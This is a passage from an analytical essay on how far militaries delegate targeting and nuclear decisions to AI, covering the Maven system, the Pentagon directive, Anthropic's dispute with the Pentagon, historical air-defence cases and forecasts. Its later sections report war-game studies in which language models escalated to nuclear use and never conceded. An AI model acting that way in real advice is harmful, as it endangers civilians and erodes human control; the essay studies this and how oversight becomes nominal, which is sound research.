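Without that number, no one can test Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions. It would be true whether staff rejected a third of the proposals or none. It also suits him, since it answers the public's main worry about AI. Officers who leak to journalists have their own reasons too, and the most troubled are probably the most likely to talk.

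Known mistakes can't replace a full count of wrong targets, because outsiders learn about a mistake when it kills many civilians in a place that reporters or satellites can see. They may never hear of one that destroyed an empty warehouse. If 1 percent of the 13,000 targets in Iran were wrong, there would have been about 130 mistaken strikes. There is also no baseline for comparison, since nobody knows how many wrong targets the same staff would have chosen without the software under the same deadlines.

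### What the Pentagon's directive restrains

Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials must review most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, under a person's supervision, are exempt. Defense One writes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, but the directive contains no such requirement. Central Command says that people select all the targets when it plans its strikes.

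The directive also has a rule for jamming. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses its link, it may attack only targets that an operator had already selected. American policy does not bind Ukraine, but under this rule a drone that lost its link could still attack a tank its operator had marked, though it could not look for another.

The directive's main rules, however, don't cover Maven, because they apply to weapons and Maven proposes targets for people to approve. The 2023 text was in force when the strikes on Iran began, but its wording may change because the White House ordered a review in mid-2026.

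### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to set limits that the directive does not. It had let the Pentagon use Claude on the condition that the Pentagon not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to agree.

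Anthropic objected to using its models to run fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best current models were not reliable enough for this, though such weapons might one day prove necessary for national defence. He did not object to Claude's work on targeting. The objection rested on fear of error, so it ought to fade if the models improve.

The Pentagon's spokesman said that the department did not want to build weapons that operated without human involvement. On paper, then, the two sides disagreed mainly about who could rule such weapons out. A military gives up some command authority if it lets a contractor's terms of service limit what an officer may order, and a Defense Secretary would understandably refuse. But if the only limit on such weapons was the department's own intention at the time, the department could drop it without asking anyone.

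Anthropic let the deadline pass. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. The attack on Iran began on 28 February, and the military continued to use Claude in it.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the supply-chain designation in a parallel case. These early rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it, and neither court decided whether a language model may choose whom to kill.

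The dispute resembles the episode of the frigate captains in 1962, when the people who refused had no power over whether the Navy adopted the computer. A company that a competitor can replace has little more power. Marshal Akhromeyev could stop the Soviet nuclear trigger because no other supplier or officer could overrule him so easily. A refusal by all the leading AI companies together would be harder for a military to get around.

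### What Washington and Beijing have said

Governments have also promised to keep people involved. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI by October 2024, Kahn and colleagues report, but China has not joined it. The declaration urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias, and is one of the few international texts to treat badly prepared people as part of the problem.

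Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its published account, quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in December, China said AI should stay "always under human control", a phrase that does not mention weapons.

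If Bessent's version is accurate, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would still permit nearly everything described above. A person was involved when an officer accepted a target that Maven had ranked, and when a pilot marked a tank for a drone to follow. A person was also involved if an Israeli officer looked at a name for 20 seconds. Only a drone that searches for its own targets would clearly break the promise, and an outside inspector would struggle to prove that a drone had done so.

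## What the history predicts for advanced AI

Using Aegis or Patriot to predict what militaries will do with advanced AI requires several assumptions. The past cases must show a real pattern, and they must be a fair sample of the occasions when that pattern could have appeared. The pattern must also have a cause that still operates when the machine is a language model.

The forecasts below are specific enough to be proved wrong, but they are tentative because the sample behind them is seriously weak. Historians know most about programmes that succeeded and weapons that hit the wrong target, and there are few of either. Even if a pattern held in five out of five independent cases, it could plausibly hold only 55 per cent of the time, because a pattern that weak would produce five in a row about once in 20 tries. The cases here are not independent, since most are American and several involve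 the same equipment.

### Five forecasts

#### Militaries will automate short-warning defence first

On this forecast, armed forces will let AI fire on its own at incoming missiles and drones before they let it choose targets on offensive missions. Defense One (2015) reported that the need for speed had led at least 30 countries to deploy defences with supervised automatic modes. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz said that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. These counts give little information about how the owners set their weapons, but the time pressure that led to the deployments will increase as drones attack in larger numbers.

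Israel's Harpy is an awkward case because it is an offensive weapon that dates from the early 1990s. Just Security gives the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as another example. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, though the manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously.

Lost communications explain these cases better than lack of time does. A safer forecast is that militaries will first let weapons fire automatically where a person cannot act in time or cannot communicate with the weapon, and where they can tolerate a mistaken shot. This also fits the Soviet decision to keep people in charge of nuclear retaliation. The forecast would be wrong if a military with working radio links and hours to spare let AI choose its targets.

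#### A costly failure to act will speed delegation

The sinking of the *Eilat* helped make the case for Aegis, and Scud attacks persuaded Patriot crews to use the automatic mode. If a drone swarm destroys an air base while its defenders are waiting for permission to fire, we should expect that military to relax its rules for approving fire against swarms within a year or so.

But a failure to act does not always lead to more automation. After the attack on the *Stark*, the Navy pressed its captains to fire sooner, which gave more authority to captains rather than to machines. At Dhahran the computer had failed, and the remedy was to correct its software. The forecast therefore depends on investigators blaming human delay, and failures often have several possible causes.

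#### Senior commanders will bind their subordinates before themselves

Admiral Burke backed a computer that some frigate captains swore they would switch off. Marshal Akhromeyev rejected a nuclear trigger that he might not have been able to stop, but the Soviet military accepted command rockets whose signal no junior officer could disobey.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, follows a similar pattern in its current AI strategy. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to track AI adoption rates and to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI (Department of War, 2026). These orders push subordinates towards AI, and the memorandum also removes a limit on the leadership by requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

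This forecast has the least support of the five. Akhromeyev may have refused the trigger because a mistake would have been catastrophic, regardless of whose choices the trigger constrained. Some leaders may also want to bind themselves. For example, a ruler who fears being killed in a first strike could deter one by making retaliation automatic. A better test would involve a machine that constrains generals where mistakes do little harm, such as software that divides spare parts between commands without letting any general overrule it. If generals readily accepted it, the forecast would look wrong.

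#### Nominal control will outlast practical control

Rules will probably keep requiring human approval after the people approving decisions have lost the time or information to judge them. This happened in the Tornado shootdown, and to the weapons coordinator who could not recheck his computer's ranking of 20 raids. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that placing a person in front of a machine gives a "false sense of security".

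Kahn also describes a case in which the Navy gave up human control openly. During a catapult launch from a carrier, F/A-18 pilots follow the flight manual by keeping their hands off the stick and watching closely, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Nobody is choosing whom to kill, so there is less need for a person whose approval makes the act acceptable. The forecast should therefore cover only decisions for which somebody may have to answer for a wrongful death.

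#### Accidents will bring partial and often temporary reclaiming

Patriot commanders tried to regain control between the two shootdowns of 2003. The Army later required human approval for shots at aircraft but kept using automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The forecast for AI is that a military will respond to a fatal accident in a similar way, restricting the weapon's use against the type of target involved, leaving its other uses alone, and loosening some of the restrictions within a few years.

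Some accidents may not lead militaries to take authority back from machines. The main technical remedies proposed after the *Vincennes* shootdown were better displays and controls, and the Pentagon gave Maven a permanent place in its budget within weeks of the strike on the school in Minab. The dead were foreign civilians in both cases, whereas the Patriots had killed American and British airmen. Militaries may reclaim more authority when a machine kills their own side, but there are too few cases to rule out other explanations, such as the lack of proof that Maven caused the Minab strike.

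### Whether the cases carry over

Older air-defence computers applied written rules to one task. Advanced AI differs from them in at least four ways, some of which should make militaries more willing to hand over decisions and others less willing.

#### It is general

The Navy had to decide separately on each computer it put aboard a ship, but the 2026 strategy would give leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. It also calls for using AI agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own) for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that agents built on language models are better suited than older software to combining data and managing a battle, and that companies are already building, testing or selling them for these tasks.

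A general-purpose model makes delegation more likely, because an office that already has one can put it to a new use without acquiring another system. It also makes errors harder to catch, because people who check each other's work may all rely on it. If an intelligence analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer each fail to catch one bad target in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one bad target in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same model and it has misread the same photograph for each of them, the figure could be close to one in ten.

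A headquarters can fairly easily stop using the model for one task, but withdrawing it altogether would be much harder once dozens of offices had cut staff or forgotten their old procedures.

#### It learns its rules from data

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The problem is extreme for nuclear warning, because engineers have no large collection of data from real attacks and would have to train a model on simulated ones.

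A careful tester should therefore delegate less to a learned system than to a written rule with the same test score. Operators may instead delegate more to the learned system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who use a model that is nearly always right get little practice in noticing its errors.

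Learned systems are also harder to correct. Patriot's engineers could narrow the written definition of an anti-radiation missile, but engineers might have to retrain a learned model and then check that it had not become worse at something else.

#### A private supplier keeps changing it

The 2026 strategy calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Frequent updates can save lives, as a quicker one would have at Dhahran. *Machine Failing* adds that commercial firms used to developing software in short cycles could reduce the risk of failures, though adapting their products to military feedback may cost too much.

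A new model may make different mistakes from the old one, so testers have to start again with each new model unless they can show that it behaves like the last. By the 3 ÷ n rule given earlier, showing that an error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. Updates probably make delegation more likely, because each one addresses some complaint about the previous model, but they also make it riskier if testing cannot keep up.

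The strategy also calls for systems with replaceable parts. That should make it easier to drop a supplier, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic, but replacing one company's model with another's does not return any decision to a person.

#### It can advise the people who decide how far to trust it

The Naval Tactical Data System could recommend which aircraft a captain should engage, but not whether the Navy should keep it. A general can now use a language model to summarise the model's own test results, compare it with a rival system and draft the rules for its use. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, argues that command authority increasingly depends on understanding how AI affects what commanders perceive and frames their options.

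This difference makes delegation more likely and more risky, and the older cases offer little guidance on it. Advice isn't binding, so a commander who would reject an automatic trigger has no obvious reason to reject an adviser. The commander will also find it harder to reclaim authority if the adviser is the one reporting its own failures. Leaders have always depended on staff with their own interests, and they can protect themselves by consulting several people, but this works less well if those people have all consulted the same model.

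### Restraint or erosion

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that militaries have reasons for restraint. They want weapons that work, which by definition excludes unreliable ones. Leaders also want to control escalation, so they avoid limiting their own options. Horowitz points out that difficulty in validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. He also notes that in 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21.

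Horowitz expects restraint to vary between countries and over time. He describes people trusting a technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as its performance warrants. Refusal can also hurt an army, as it probably did in the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were already available. Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to take more risks with AI in nuclear matters, and he names North Korea and possibly Pakistan.

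Kahn adds that armed forces have unusual control over the people who use their systems, through testing, training and doctrine. There is also some evidence of restraint in the use of current weapons. Just Security notes that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an attack drone, could pursue a chosen target after losing contact, but operators still flew them for most of the mission.

The main reply is that a military can want a weapon to work without knowing whether it does. The Army wanted Patriot to work, and still fielded it with a fault that tests had revealed. The 2026 strategy also explicitly changes the balance Horowitz relies on. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. A military that tests less will find out about unreliable weapons later, and the Pentagon's budget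 request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Paul Scharre presents the case that human control will erode in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Drone swarms will be more than people can handle, so defenders will automate, and their enemies will then automate more. As machines take over tasks from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, people will no longer be able to supervise everything and will have to trust the system. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that war might eventually become too fast for humans to control, though this could take several decades.

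Human review can weaken even if no commander orders it and the regulations still require human approval. Suppose 20 officers each work eight hours a day and spend ten minutes on every proposed target. Together they can review 960 proposals a day. If better software produces 9,600 a day and the staff stays the same, they have one minute for each.

Patriot is the best historical evidence for Scharre's view, since the Army went from advising against automatic mode in 1984 to making it the default in 2002. Drone warfare in Ukraine is a more recent example, as jamming has pushed both armies to automate the final attack. The U.S. Navy says its data and AI strategy will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". If this applies to weapons, people under immediate pressure would make more of these choices.

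But rivalry does not always lead militaries to delegate decisions. Soldiers in Ukraine also adopted optical-fibre drones, which resist jamming and keep the pilot in control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI to spread less easily in physical autonomous systems than in analysis and decision support. Scharre himself blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture for slowing adoption. In a summary of his interview by Luisa Rodriguez, he also disputes that there is an arms race in spending, since AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

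Horowitz and Scharre disagree less than this division suggests. Scharre also thinks militaries will want rules so that their weapons function as intended, and he considers the loss of trust in Patriot after the second shootdown even more damaging than the shootdowns. Their important disagreement is about when officers will discover that a system is unreliable. Horowitz's argument should hold if they discover this before they depend on the system, but if they discover it afterwards, they may keep using the system because they no longer have the people to do the work.

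Militaries seem more likely to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, because a state with a secure arsenal gains little from automating it. Human control seems more likely to erode in conventional targeting, where each small step toward automation saves time and few of the errors become public.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play leaders or advisers. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation.

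Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the average score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered it by 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature.

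The study ran only ten simulations for each condition, on one model. The result is also less reassuring than the paper suggests. If fewer than 50 extra words of instructions can make a model much less aggressive, a different 50 might make it more so, and a military is unlikely to make public the instructions it gives its models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself, so Payne's percentages correspond to the following counts.

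| Model | Made nuclear signals or went further | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

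Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and on all eight with one. Payne admits that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. However, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simpler game. Four models played 320 games, 80 under each set of rules. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games and in all the games that players knew would end after ten rounds, but in only 42.5 per cent of those in which players could communicate.

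Models that answer as advisers look more cautious. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of its answers, and recommended using them in less than 2 per cent.

Payne's counts cover whole games, which explains part of the gap between these results and his. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. Payne's models used them in a far larger share of games, so the setting probably mattered too. His players were losing or gaining territory against an opponent, and every game ended with a winner.

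The finding on consistency may be more useful to a military. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, reordering the options each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

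None of these experiments measures what militaries will delegate. They test how a model chooses in a game, while delegation depends on who consults the model, what else those people know and whether they can reject its advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that multiple-choice questions do not resemble real use. Alarming behaviour in simulations might also reduce delegation, if a government responded by keeping the models away from nuclear planning. Researchers could learn more about delegation by giving staff officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions.

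### Signs to watch

Four kinds of evidence would help to distinguish restraint from erosion.

| Sign | Expected under restraint | Expected under erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Default modes | Automatic fire stays limited to fast attacks or broken links | Automatic fire becomes the default against slower targets |
| Staffing | The number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals | Proposals multiply while reviewers stay the same or decline |
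| Override rates | Rejections rise when the system gets worse | Rejections stay near zero however well it performs |
| Punishment after errors | Officers may safely reject advice they have reason to doubt | Rejecting correct advice costs more than following wrong advice |

Default modes are also the best test of the forecasts about short-warning defence and accidents. If a military tightens a default after a fatal error, the date it loosens the default again will show whether people took back control only temporarily. If a default changes soon after an enemy attack gets through, that would support the forecast about failures to act.

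A low override rate could mean that the software is good or that reviewers are inattentive. A military could find out which by secretly adding false targets to the list and blocking strikes on any that reviewers approve. If reviewers approve most of the false targets, their control is nominal. Repeating the test as the workload rises would show how many proposals a staff can handle before its checking fails.

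Comparing ranks is useful for judging the forecast about senior commanders. For example, a headquarters might require its lieutenants to explain every time they reject the computer's advice, while its generals ignore the same software without explanation.

Outsiders can see little of this now. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require AI-enabled and autonomous systems to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, but would not ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets. The repository could supply some of the missing evidence about ordinary errors, but it could not show how many proposals officers rejected.
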